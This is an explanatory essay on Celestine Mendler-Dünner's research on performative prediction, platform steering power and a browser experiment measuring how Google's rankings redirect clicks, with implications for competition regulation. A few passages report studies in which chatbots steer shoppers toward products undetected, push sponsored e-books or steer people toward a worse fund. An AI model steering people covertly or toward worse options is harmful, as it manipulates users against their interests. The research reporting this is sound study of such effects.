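# Celestine Mendler-Dünner's views on algorithmic steering, platform power and the societal risks of AI

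## Why she says that predictions change what they predict

Celestine Mendler-Dünner, born in 1990, is a machine learning researcher who studies how predictive models affect the people whose behaviour they predict. She did her doctorate at ETH Zurich and IBM Research, then a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley. She then moved to Tübingen, Germany, where she led the Algorithms and Society group and held posts at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute, a centre for AI research. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, she was among its first principal investigators when it opened in 2023, and she left for ETH Zurich in September 2026. The ETH Board announced her appointment there as Associate Professor of Artificial Intelligence in *18 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2025).

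She has rarely set out her views in public on her own. In 2023 she gave an invited talk, *Performativity and Power in Prediction*, at a fairness workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In May 2024 she was the guest on a video podcast. The notice for it, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Algorithms and their Impact on Society* (2024), lists among her topics whether predictions describe outcomes or steer them. According to Cyber Valley, the research network behind the podcast, she also talks about music streaming, recommendations and Google Maps. Short pieces by her institutes deal mostly with her career. Her arguments are in papers with co-authors. The fullest statement is *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey she wrote with Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen.

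### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

Her central claim is that a prediction about people often changes what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this causal influence performativity, and they introduce it with two everyday cases. In the first, a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. In the second, a traffic service's forecast of a clear road is self-negating because drivers switch to that road and fill it up. Someone who knew exactly how drivers behaved before the forecast was published would still mispredict the traffic on that road.

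Economists worried about this long before recommender systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast published with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought the same problem affected predictions about the social world in general, but that forecasting natural events was fundamentally different. He also noticed that a monopoly forecast would have a stronger effect than one of several competing forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors later turned that remark into a measure called performative power, the largest average change in participants that a firm can cause through an algorithmic action available to it.

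Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, published formal replies in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody reacts to, from public ones, which can alter events, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. If ŷ is a forecast between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome after it is published, the forecast comes true when R(ŷ) = ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it can't be higher. If R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome, the two must be equal for at least one forecast in that range. So a forecaster can in principle account for the public's reaction and publish a number that turns out right.

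This proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. It also assumes that outcomes change continuously with the forecast, which they may not. If a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, outcomes jump at the cutoff. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses both problems for forecasts that influence outcomes but not people's other characteristics. He shows that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average, overall and within many subgroups, however abruptly people respond, though the forecaster must sometimes randomise between forecasts. This is a very strong answer to Morgenstern, but Perdomo argues that forecasts that come true are often not the ones a forecaster should want.

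### Learning and steering

Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought the problem into machine learning in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Textbook theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. The risk of a model with parameters θ, written Risk(θ, D), is its average error on data from D, and training means looking for the θ with the lowest risk.

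Performative prediction replaces the fixed D with a distribution map, a function that takes a model θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys that model. The map can cover changes in outcomes, such as who clicks, and changes in people's features, such as what an applicant does to improve a credit score. Morgenstern considered the influence of one central forecast about the whole economy, whereas in performative prediction a model makes a separate prediction for each person and the effects of those predictions add up.

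Two standards for a good model follow from this. A performatively stable model looks optimal on the data its own deployment produces. In symbols, θ* is stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ. An analyst who collects fresh data and retrains will get the same model back and see no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Performative optimality is a harder standard. A performatively optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), so each candidate is judged on the data it would itself produce.

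The survey then splits the second quantity in two. Suppose a model φ is live today and the firm considers replacing it with θ. Then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is the new model's error on the current population. Lowering it is learning, which is what machine learning has always studied. The bracket is the change in error that comes from shifting the population, and making it negative is steering. The equation is a tautology, as its authors say, but it shows that a firm can get a low error either by predicting people better or by changing them.

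An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose a platform predicts the same click probability q for every user, and a share 0.4 + 0.4q of users then click. If the platform predicts 0, 40% click, and if it predicts 1, 80% do. The forecast comes true when q = 0.4 + 0.4q, which gives q = 2/3. Now suppose the platform has deployed that forecast and is considering higher ones. The error is the average squared difference between q and what each user does (1 for a click, 0 for none).

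| Forecast q | Error on the data from q = 2/3 | Share who click once q is live | Error once q is live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.222 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 72% | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 80% | 0.200 |

The forecast q = 1, which predicts that every user will click, fits the existing data badly. Once live, however, it has the lowest error of any possible forecast. Compared with the forecast that comes true, its learning term is 0.111 worse, but the steering term contributes −0.133, so its total error is 0.022 lower. It is still wrong about a fifth of the users. The platform has lowered its error by making people more predictable, since a population in which 80% click is more uniform than one in which two thirds do.

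Ordinary retraining would not find the steering forecast. If the platform deployed q = 1 and then retrained on the result, it would see 80% of users click and lower its forecast to 0.8. Then 72% would click, and further rounds would bring the forecast back to 2/3. To find the steering forecast, the platform has to try different forecasts on its users or model how they respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, in general, stability is easy to check from current data but optimality is hard to check, because current data usually don't show how an untried model would perform once deployed.

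Whether retraining converges depends on the strength of the feedback. The 2020 paper proved that it converges to a single stable model if changing the model shifts the data little enough relative to the curvature of the loss. In a solo paper, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Hardt studies linear feedback like that in the example, where the average outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus β times the prediction. In the example β is 0.4, so each round of retraining removes 60% of the remaining distance to 2/3. Starting from q = 0, the next forecasts are 0.4, 0.56 and 0.624. When β is above 1, plain retraining diverges, but Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on big predictions makes it converge to a scaled version of the stable signal.

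He also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to reveal β. The forecast rises by 0.4 and then by 0.16, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is β, here 0.4. A platform whose users responded in this simple way could calculate its own influence from its training logs. This method fails if the environment drifts between rounds, as it presumably does on a real platform.

Perdomo gives a more extreme case of a forecast that comes true and is still bad. An event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 will match outcomes almost perfectly. The squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible here, while forecasting 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01. The case is artificial, but it shows that matching outcomes guarantees very little about accuracy when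 the forecaster could have influenced the outcomes.

### Is it the prediction that acts?

The video example leaves out the platform's rule for placing videos, which gives good positions to those with high predicted click probabilities. The visitor sees a video at the top of the page because of this rule, but never sees the prediction itself. One could object that the display decision alone changes the visitor's behavior, because nobody would behave any differently if the platform computed the same number and ignored it.

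This describes the mechanism correctly, and Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors don't deny it. Hardt uses predicted watch time as an example and says the prediction matters because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The distribution map takes in a model and returns data without specifying a mechanism, so it leaves the display rule implicit. This causes no problem while the rule stays fixed. If the platform changes the rule but keeps the model, the same predictions have different effects, so a recommender's performativity depends on both the model and the display rule. The traffic forecast is a clearer case because drivers read the forecast and respond to it directly.

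The display rule also affects which videos look good. Suppose, in another invented example, that the platform gives weak promotion (β = 0.2) to a video with a stable signal of 0.4 and stronger promotion (β = 0.5) to one with a stable signal of 0.3. In Hardt's model the stable prediction is the signal divided by 1 − β, so retraining settles on 0.5 for the first video and 0.6 for the second. The worse video gets the higher prediction, and the data match that prediction.

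Separating the effect of a prediction from everything else is hard in practice. In a 2022 paper that the survey summarises, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues treated the outcome as a function of a person's features, the prediction that person received, and noise. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) credits them with introducing this setting, now known as outcome performativity. They proposed recording every prediction and using it as an extra input when learning what determines outcomes. But a model usually computes its prediction from the same features. If it does so smoothly and without randomness, people with the same features always get the same prediction, and the data can't show what effect a different one would have had. The method works if the firm randomised some predictions, or if the model gives out a few discrete labels, so that nearly identical people can get different ones.

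### A test in Wisconsin's schools

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that "any significant social prediction problem has some aspect of performativity to it". One place to look for performativity is the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features to estimate each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time, and labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels to decide which new students to look at first. The system was meant to prevent the dropouts it predicted, so if it worked, a high-risk label would make a student less likely to drop out.

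Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, which Hardt co-wrote without Mendler-Dünner. The system ranked students well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But its scores were consistently too pessimistic. Self-negating warnings would produce that pattern, but so would a badly fitted model, so the pessimism alone doesn't show that the warnings changed outcomes.

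To isolate the label's effect, the researchers compared students just above and just below its cutoff. The department labeled students high-risk when an adjusted score fell below 0.785. Students on either side of that cutoff are practically alike, so a jump in graduation rates there should come from the label and whatever the school did in response.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% interval | Students near the cutoff |
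| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

Both estimates are in the direction that self-negation would predict, but the data are too noisy to rule out zero or to distinguish a five-point effect from no effect. An effect of that size would be large, roughly the gap in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

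The labels might have done little for several reasons. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the department never prescribed what schools should do with the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded which interventions followed. Logging on to see the scores was voluntary. Perdomo and colleagues think it plausible that a lack of guidance and resources was part of the reason. As far as they could test, how often schools used the system did not explain the result.

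So the best evidence from a case where predictions were meant to change outcomes is inconclusive. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the interval leaves room for a large effect and the comparison covers only students near a cutoff, where the alternative to one label is the next label down. The bigger problem is that "some aspect" is such a weak requirement that no noisy null result could show that a system fails to meet it. The category is also broad. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey of the field, argues that even adversarial attacks, where someone alters an input slightly to fool a model, can count as performative prediction.

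Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that the strength of performativity depends on the scale, reach and visibility of whoever makes the prediction. A ranking that every visitor to a large platform sees has far more of all three than a score on a portal that counsellors may not open. The ranking also affects what people do without anyone having to decide to help.

### What the framework leaves out

The basic distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same data, whether the model is new or has been in use for ten years. Other researchers have built versions with memory, and the survey presents the original's simplicity as a virtue. The map also accounts for only one cause of change, the deployment of the model, although populations change for many other reasons.

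Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name two forms of performativity that their framework doesn't capture. One comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied how economic theory changes financial markets. The standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts that the model came true in part because it shaped what traders did. In this form of performativity, the practice of applying a theory changes the market, even if no individual prediction has an effect of its own.

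The other is what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect, in which classifying people creates new social categories and keeps changing them. According to the survey, this happens in machine learning too, and the formalism doesn't adequately describe it. In the Wisconsin case, a distribution map could represent a change in how many students graduate after getting a high-risk label, but it has no obvious way to represent a change in what teachers and students take "high risk" to mean.

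*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* complains more broadly that the literature on performative prediction treats performativity as a technical challenge to solve. It argues that performativity is the basic condition of all applied machine learning, and that institutions should keep engaging with it instead of looking for an equilibrium. The complaint fairly describes the work on retraining, much of which asks when the loop between model and data will settle down. It fits the distinction between learning and steering less well, since there a firm may have reason to leave the equilibrium. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also want systems to be judged on performativity as well as accuracy and computational efficiency, and a perfectly stable model could still do badly on that criterion.

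## What it means for a platform to have the power to steer

A platform can gain from steering only if people respond to what it does. An app that predicts traffic for a few hundred drivers can publish any forecast it likes and the roads will look the same, while an app with millions of drivers can empty a road or fill it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, built a measure of power on this difference. (Meena Jagadeesan was then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

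1. A platform's predictions change what people do.
2. How much they change it depends on the platform's position, such as how many people it reaches and how easily those people could go elsewhere.
3. The ability to influence what other people do is a form of power.
4. So the amount of change a platform can cause by altering its predictions is a measure of its power.

If power means influence over behaviour, this is close to true by definition. A short summary of the work, also titled *Performative Power* (Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022), starts from a dictionary definition of that kind. But competition authorities usually mean something narrower, roughly a firm's freedom from pressure by its rivals, and it isn't obvious that influence over users tracks that. A popular film critic can influence many people without being anything like a monopolist. So the three authors also check, in a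 simple market model, whether their measure changes with competition as economists would expect.

### The definition

A firm's performative power is

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) describes what participant u does now, and z_f(u) describes what u would do if the firm took action f. The distance, dist, measures how different the two are. E averages over chance, and the sum divided by |U| averages over everyone in the population U. The supremum, sup, is the largest average that any available action could produce.

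The population can be any group that deals with the firm. On a video site it could be viewers, with z as the hours they spend on some genre, or creators, with z as the length and type of their videos. The same site can have a lot of power over one group and little over the other. The actions are things the firm could do at a fixed point in time, usually deploying a different model. The definition uses the action with the largest effect, so it measures what the firm could do, and a platform that has never changed its ranking can still have high power.

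Performative power averages the size of each person's change, so opposite changes don't cancel. If half of the viewers would watch an hour more and the other half an hour less, total viewing would stay the same, but the average change would be one hour. But the average doesn't show how the change is spread. A platform that could ruin ten creators out of a million has almost no performative power over creators as a group. An investigator who cares about those ten has to define the population as those ten alone.

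Suppose a platform has 1,000 users who each watch one item, and the distance is 1 if a user switches to another item and 0 otherwise. The strongest ranking change available would make 200 of them switch, so the platform's performative power is the average change, 200/1,000 = 0.2. A researcher who could only test a weaker change, one that moves 120 users, would learn that performative power is at least 0.12. The effect of any one available action is a lower bound, so people outside the firm can use the measure. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later gave conditions for estimating such effects without an experiment in *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023).

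### How much a firm can gain

A model that a firm trains on its current population may have a higher error once deployed than the best possible model, which takes people's reactions into account. Hardt and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the most that the error on a data point can change when that point moves by one unit of distance.

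The proof starts from the fact that no action moves the population by more than P on average from where it is now. Any two actions therefore lead to populations at most 2P apart, and a given model's error can differ by at most 2LP between those populations. Applying this once to the trained model and once to the best one gives the bound of 4LP.

When P is zero, the firm gains nothing from steering and can only learn. The authors compare such a firm to a price taker, such as a wheat farmer too small to affect the price of wheat. A firm with high power resembles a price maker, which can move the market to its own advantage.

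The bound is much less informative when P isn't close to zero. In the earlier example, a share 0.4 + 0.4q of users click if the platform predicts q, and the platform currently predicts 2/3. It could change clicks most by predicting 0, which would cut them from 67% to 40%. That gives a P of about 0.27, assuming no user reacts in the opposite direction. L is 1, so the bound allows a gain of 1.07, although the squared error can't exceed 1. The actual gain from steering was 0.022. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the bound isn't always tight. Predicting 0 would also raise the platform's error from 0.222 to 0.4, so a firm's measured power can come entirely from an action it has no reason to take.

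Hardt and colleagues also consider several firms trying to steer the same population. They assume that the firms share one goal and users split evenly among them, so each of C firms has 1/C of a monopolist's power. As C grows, the firms' models approach a performatively stable one, as though no firm were steering. If the firms collude, they choose the model a monopolist would. In the click example, a monopolist predicts 1, two competing firms predict 0.75, ten predict about 0.68, and the limit is 2/3.

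### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

To compare their measure with market power, the authors use a model called strategic classification. A firm accepts or rejects participants based on their features, which participants can change at a cost. For instance, a video platform might promote every channel above some score, and creators might re-edit their videos to reach it. The model assumes that participants know the rule and change their features exactly when acceptance is worth the cost. It also assumes that these changes don't make anyone a better candidate.

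Suppose promotion is worth 10 to each creator, the best alternative elsewhere is worth 4, and each extra point of score takes effort equivalent to 1. Creators will then add at most 6 points, because the firm can only extract effort up to the surplus it offers over the best alternative. Outside options therefore reduce the firm's power, and if the surplus is zero, the firm has no power even without a direct rival. A monopolist whose creators have nowhere else to go can get them to put in effort worth up to the full 10, the most the model allows.

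With a single cutoff, however, only creators up to 6 points below it react. Those above it don't need to, and those further below don't find it worth the effort. If the firm can set each creator's cutoff 6 points above their current score, everybody moves by 6 points. This is why full personalisation maximises power in the model.

A second firm can reduce power to zero. For this result, the authors assume a single score and participants who always go to the firm with the lower cutoff. Firms gain from accepting good participants, lose the same amount from accepting bad ones, and never choose a cutoff that loses money overall. They undercut each other until both have the lowest cutoff that breaks even. If one firm then raises its cutoff, everyone goes to the rival and nobody's features change. Lowering the cutoff would change people's behaviour, but the authors rule this out because it loses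 money. The result mirrors Bertrand competition, the textbook case where two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

Real platforms are not identical goods. A person who leaves a social network leaves friends behind, and a rival video site has different videos. If users stay when a platform changes its ranking, a rival hardly reduces its power. Assuming that participants are perfectly rational is also unrealistic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that models of this kind predict abrupt jumps in behaviour that often don't match what people do.

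The best reply is that the model is only a check on the definition, which doesn't assume perfect substitutes or rational users. If a platform's rivals are weak, its measured power should be high. This reply seems right, but it leaves the theorems with a modest role. A regulator can't use them to predict how much power a platform will have in a market with two or three unequal platforms, so somebody has to measure it.

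### Why not use prices or market share?

Hardt and colleagues argue that two of economists' measures of market power fit digital platforms badly. The Lerner index measures how far a firm can raise its price above the cost of producing one more unit. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of all firms' market shares.

Many platforms charge their users nothing, so their power can't be measured by comparing price with cost, and nobody knows what the same market would look like under perfect competition. Market share is a good guide to power only if customers are slow to switch, which is hard to assume when opening an account elsewhere is free and takes a minute. Market share also counts a dormant account the same as a person who spends four hours a day on the site. Neither measure captures users' habits, such as sticking to one platform or clicking on whatever is at the top.

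Calculating market shares also requires deciding which firms are in the market, which is difficult for a platform that serves viewers, creators and advertisers at once. If a regulator overlooks a rival, the market shares it calculates will be wrong, but an experiment that measures performative power will still pick up the rival's effect because users will respond less to the platform's changes.

However, the choice of population brings back some of the difficulty. Suppose a search engine can redirect half of the visitors it sends to a shop, but sends only a tenth of the shop's visitors. Its power is 0.5 over the visitors it sends and 0.05 over the shop's traffic as a whole. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner likewise argue that neither control over the traffic on a site nor a large market share is enough by itself. A regulator still needs to know the share and decide whose traffic matters.

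### The investigator's choices

The number also depends on how distance is measured. It was 0.2 in the example with 1,000 users. In their work on recommendations, Hardt and colleagues describe each user by the probability of consuming each item and add up all the differences. A user who switches counts twice, once for the item dropped and once for the item gained, so the number in the example would be 0.4. The choice of actions can matter far more, because every popular service is enormously powerful if shutting it down counts as an action.

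Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) accept this in *An engine not a camera*, calling performative power "a family of definitions" whose meaning depends on how an investigator specifies it. For their own experiment on search results, they modelled the actions on conduct in the European Commission's case against Google and used clicks as the outcome. This approach works well for testing a specific allegation, but less well for ranking firms by power, which would require comparable populations, actions and distances for all of them. Market share also depends on the investigator's choices, and the formula for performative power at least requires investigators to state theirs.

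An investigator can also overlook whole kinds of action. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) studies institutions that show people one model, which they adapt to, but use a hidden one to make decisions about them. A misleading announcement could count as an action under the definition, but P would only measure how much people changed. It would be the same for a true announcement that changed people just as much.

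Other actions work through users' effects on each other. In the theoretical model in *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026), users want to act in step with others, and the platform chooses whose posts they see. Showing more posts from the users most inclined to act raises collective action, and showing more from the least inclined lowers it. The two extremes are the limits of the collective action the platform can induce. The definition of performative power covers such effects because it compares the whole population before and after an action. An experiment that changes one user's feed at a time could miss most of these effects.

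### Steering by chatbots

Several experiments on AI assistants come close to measuring performative power, though they weren't designed to. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant before making a hypothetical choice between two products. The researchers estimate that 36% of consumers would switch if the assistant pushed the other product, and 39% of participants didn't notice the steering. If the assistant now pushes one product and its only alternative is to push the other, its performative power is 0.36.

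In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, 61.2% picked a sponsored product, compared with 22.4% when sponsored products were only placed prominently in search results. Persuasion therefore changed the choices of at least roughly 39% of people compared with search placement. This effect is very large, but both studies measured it among people whom the researchers had assigned to an assistant. A real assistant's power over a market also depends on how many people shop through it and whether they would leave if it became pushy.

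Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) classified 18.3% of the turns in a set of ChatGPT conversations as successful steering and another 24.6% as failed attempts. Converting these percentages into a value of P would require knowing what those users would have done if ChatGPT had suggested something else.

### Power is not harm

One could still ask why a regulator should care about what a firm could do rather than what it does. Another objection is that performative power counts changes in behaviour whether they are good or bad for the people who change. For example, *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave participants a choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points,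 and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30.

Hardt and colleagues agree that power and harm are different, and say that inferring harm from power takes further argument. They see a high value as a reason to investigate. Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner go slightly further and call it a reason for concern, since it implies a lot of control, but they too say that whether a firm uses that control for good or bad depends on its incentives. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same distinction in a grid for assessing predictive systems, with the strength of performativity on one axis and the size of its consequences, good or bad, on the other.

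In the model of strategic classification, the more power a platform has, the higher it sets its cutoff and the more effort creators waste. Suppose the video platform would promote channels scoring 50 or more if no creator adjusted. It knows that creators will add up to 6 points, so it sets the cutoff at 56. It promotes the same channels as it would have at 50, but creators who start between 50 and 56 now have to raise their scores to be promoted. For a creator who starts at 50, the effort cancels out the entire benefit of promotion.

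## Measuring steering in online search and regulating digital markets

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, a site that lists different shops' offers for a product. According to the Commission, an update to Google's search algorithm had pushed rival comparison sites down the ordinary results, often by several places, while Google's own service appeared in eye-catching boxes that rivals couldn't use. How much this hurt the rivals depends on how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging its page. The Commission had analysed this, and Google challenged its methods on appeal.

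Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran an independent experiment on steering in online search. One of the three authors, Gabriele Carovano, is at the Italian Competition Authority, but the paper gives the authors' own opinions. Its title, *An engine not a camera*, comes from MacKenzie's book on financial models. Here it means that a search engine's ranking moves traffic and doesn't merely reflect what is online.

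### The experiment

The researchers couldn't change Google's algorithm, so they changed how its results looked to users. They wrote a Chrome extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page before it loaded, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid parts of the page, and revealed it. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for a user to notice. The extension added nothing to the page and didn't record what people searched for or which sites they visited.

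The researchers tested seven arrangements of Google's results page, including the untouched page. Three swapped two of the top three ordinary results. One hid the Shopping boxes, one hid the boxes and the ads at the top, and one hid the boxes and those ads and also swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected little data, they tested only a swap of the first two results. They deliberately kept all the changes small. The Commission had tried an experiment on Bing during its investigation and had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

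From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension for their everyday searches and produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were being studied, and clicks where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

| Change on Google | Clicks lost by the demoted result |
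| --- | --- |
| First result moves to second place | 44% (from 43% of all clicks to 24%) |
| First result moves to third place | More than half (a drop of 27 points) |
| Second result moves to third place | 39% |

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average, which wouldn't happen if people clicked only according to fixed preferences. A search engine's click data would therefore appear to confirm its ranking even if the wrong result were on top. For this reason, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say the rankings are close to performatively stable. Google's order still isn't arbitrary, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

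On pages that had them, Shopping boxes got 22.4% of clicks and ads got nearly 30%. The extension could only remove these elements, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding them by using the page without them as the starting point. The next table shows the share of its clicks that the top result loses when these elements are added.

| Added to the page | Top result stays first | Top result also drops to second |
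| --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping box | 23% | 53% |
| Shopping box and ads | 44% | 66% |

The two effects roughly multiply. Boxes and ads leave the top result with 56% of its clicks, and the demotion then removes a little less than half of the remaining clicks.

The 66% figure matters most for what follows, but it comes from a small part of the data. Only 3.2% of the recorded events had a Shopping box, which is about 1,500 clicks spread over seven arrangements. If the groups were about equal, the figure compares two groups of roughly 200 clicks each. A rough 95% interval around the underlying drop of 25 points would then be at least plus or minus 8 points, and wider in practice because the same few dozen people produced all of the clicks. The effect is clearly large, but the second digit of the 66% figure is not reliable.

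The swap seemed to have an even larger effect on Bing. The researchers suspect this is because Bing puts more ads and special results between the ordinary ones. But they had only about 600 Bing searches, and they ask readers to treat the result with caution.

The participants were also a convenience sample. The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, told them what the study was for, and knew little about them besides their age and language. The Commission's 2017 decision gives the finding some outside support, because it reported a similar loss in the UK for a search result that fell two places.

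### From clicks to a lower bound on power

In the simplest case, the causal effect of position is the change in the share of people who choose the top item when the platform swaps it with the second one. For Google, that is 43% minus 24%, or 19 percentage points. A platform's performative power is the largest average change it could cause by an available action. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2022 that this power is at least as large as the effect of position if users don't affect one another.

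The proof relies on a platform's ability to swap the top two items for every user at once by slightly adjusting its ranking scores. Performative power is at least as large as the effect of this swap. The swap's full effect is at least as large as the measured one, because the experiment records only the net change in clicks on one result, while performative power also counts changes that cancel out.

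The assumption about users is needed because the experiment changes one search at a time, while the platform would change them all. If a music service with public charts demotes a song for everyone, the song gets fewer plays, falls in the charts and then loses more plays. An experiment on scattered users would not capture that further loss. The assumption is more plausible in search. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect it to hold for search ads within a short time window, because users generally don't see each other's clicks.

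But the experiment is also valid only if one search does not influence the same person's next search. If Google permanently made its ranking worse, some users might learn to scroll further or switch to a competitor, so the long-run effect could be smaller than the measured one. The result is therefore best understood as a lower bound on what Google could do in the short run.

The same theorem lets investigators reuse older studies. Hardt and colleagues use an estimate by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam, who found that moving a search ad from the second slot to the first brought 0.0048 more clicks per display. This gives a lower bound of 0.0048 on performative power. An ad in the second slot got only about 0.023 clicks per display, so the move raised the advertiser's clicks by 21%. The relative increase is more useful than the absolute one for the firm that gains or loses the clicks.

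### A comparison site's traffic

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the relative number to estimate how much of a comparison shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They call the calculation a thought experiment:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

| Factor | What it stands for | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | Assumed, close to a figure in the Google Shopping decision |
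| 0.7 | Share of those referrals that come while the site is in the top two ordinary results | Assumed |
| 0.8 | Allowance for a 20% weaker effect in second place | Assumed |
| 0.66 | Share of clicks the top result loses when it drops one place and the page gains ads and boxes | Measured |

The first factor has some support. According to the decision, up to 82% of the traffic to comparison shopping sites in the European Economic Area came through Google search. The experiment paper dates this figure to 2022 and the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner to 2012. The decision is from 2017, so the survey's date must be right and the figure is old. The third factor looks cautious, because in the experiment the second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped one place, only about a tenth less than the 44% the first result lost. No data supports the 0.7.

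The paper describes the estimate as conservative, and in some ways it is. It leaves out visitors who arrive when the site is third or lower, and it assumes a drop of one place when the actual demotions were often larger. But the 0.66 includes the effect of ads, which were not part of the conduct in the Google Shopping case. With boxes alone, that factor is 0.53 and the estimate falls from 30% to 24%. With the original 0.66, the estimate would fall to 13% if only 30% of the referrals came while the site was in the top two. The calculation also treats every lost click as a lost visit, although some people who know the site would type in its address. So the 30% figure is a reasonable illustration of the method, but it isn't an estimate for any real site.

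### What she proposes to regulators

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt mainly propose that competition authorities should use experiments like this as evidence in market investigations. Powermeter needed no cooperation from Google or Microsoft, so an authority could in principle run a larger version with a representative sample. They also propose using the method to compare search engines and to test whether remedies work.

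An authority could test a remedy fairly simply by repeating the same measurement afterwards, instead of guessing the effect from the new design. Suppose that demotion and a box together reduce a rival's clicks by half before the remedy. A reduction of 5% afterwards would mean the remedy had removed most of the effect, while 45% would mean the change was mostly cosmetic.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also argue that performative power can support and quantify claims that a platform "steers" its users. No law requires this measurement, and how the approach fits existing legal frameworks is, according to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, an open question.

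### Google Shopping and Amazon

In 2021, the General Court of the European Union dismissed Google's challenge to the 2017 fine, finding that Google "departed from competition on the merits", and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. The remaining dispute is about what happened afterwards. According to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*, Google told a tribunal in June 2026 that it had acted to end the practices, and denied that it still put rival comparison sites at a disadvantage. A new experiment could test that claim for today's search page, but it couldn't show what users would have clicked on in earlier years.

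Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's second case is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2023 suit against Amazon. The FTC alleges in its complaint that Amazon "deliberately steers shoppers away from offers not featured in the Buy Box", the panel on a product page with the main purchase buttons. According to *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, an Action Network campaign page that supports the suit, the FTC also accuses Amazon of penalising sellers who charge less elsewhere, for instance by suppressing their products in search results.

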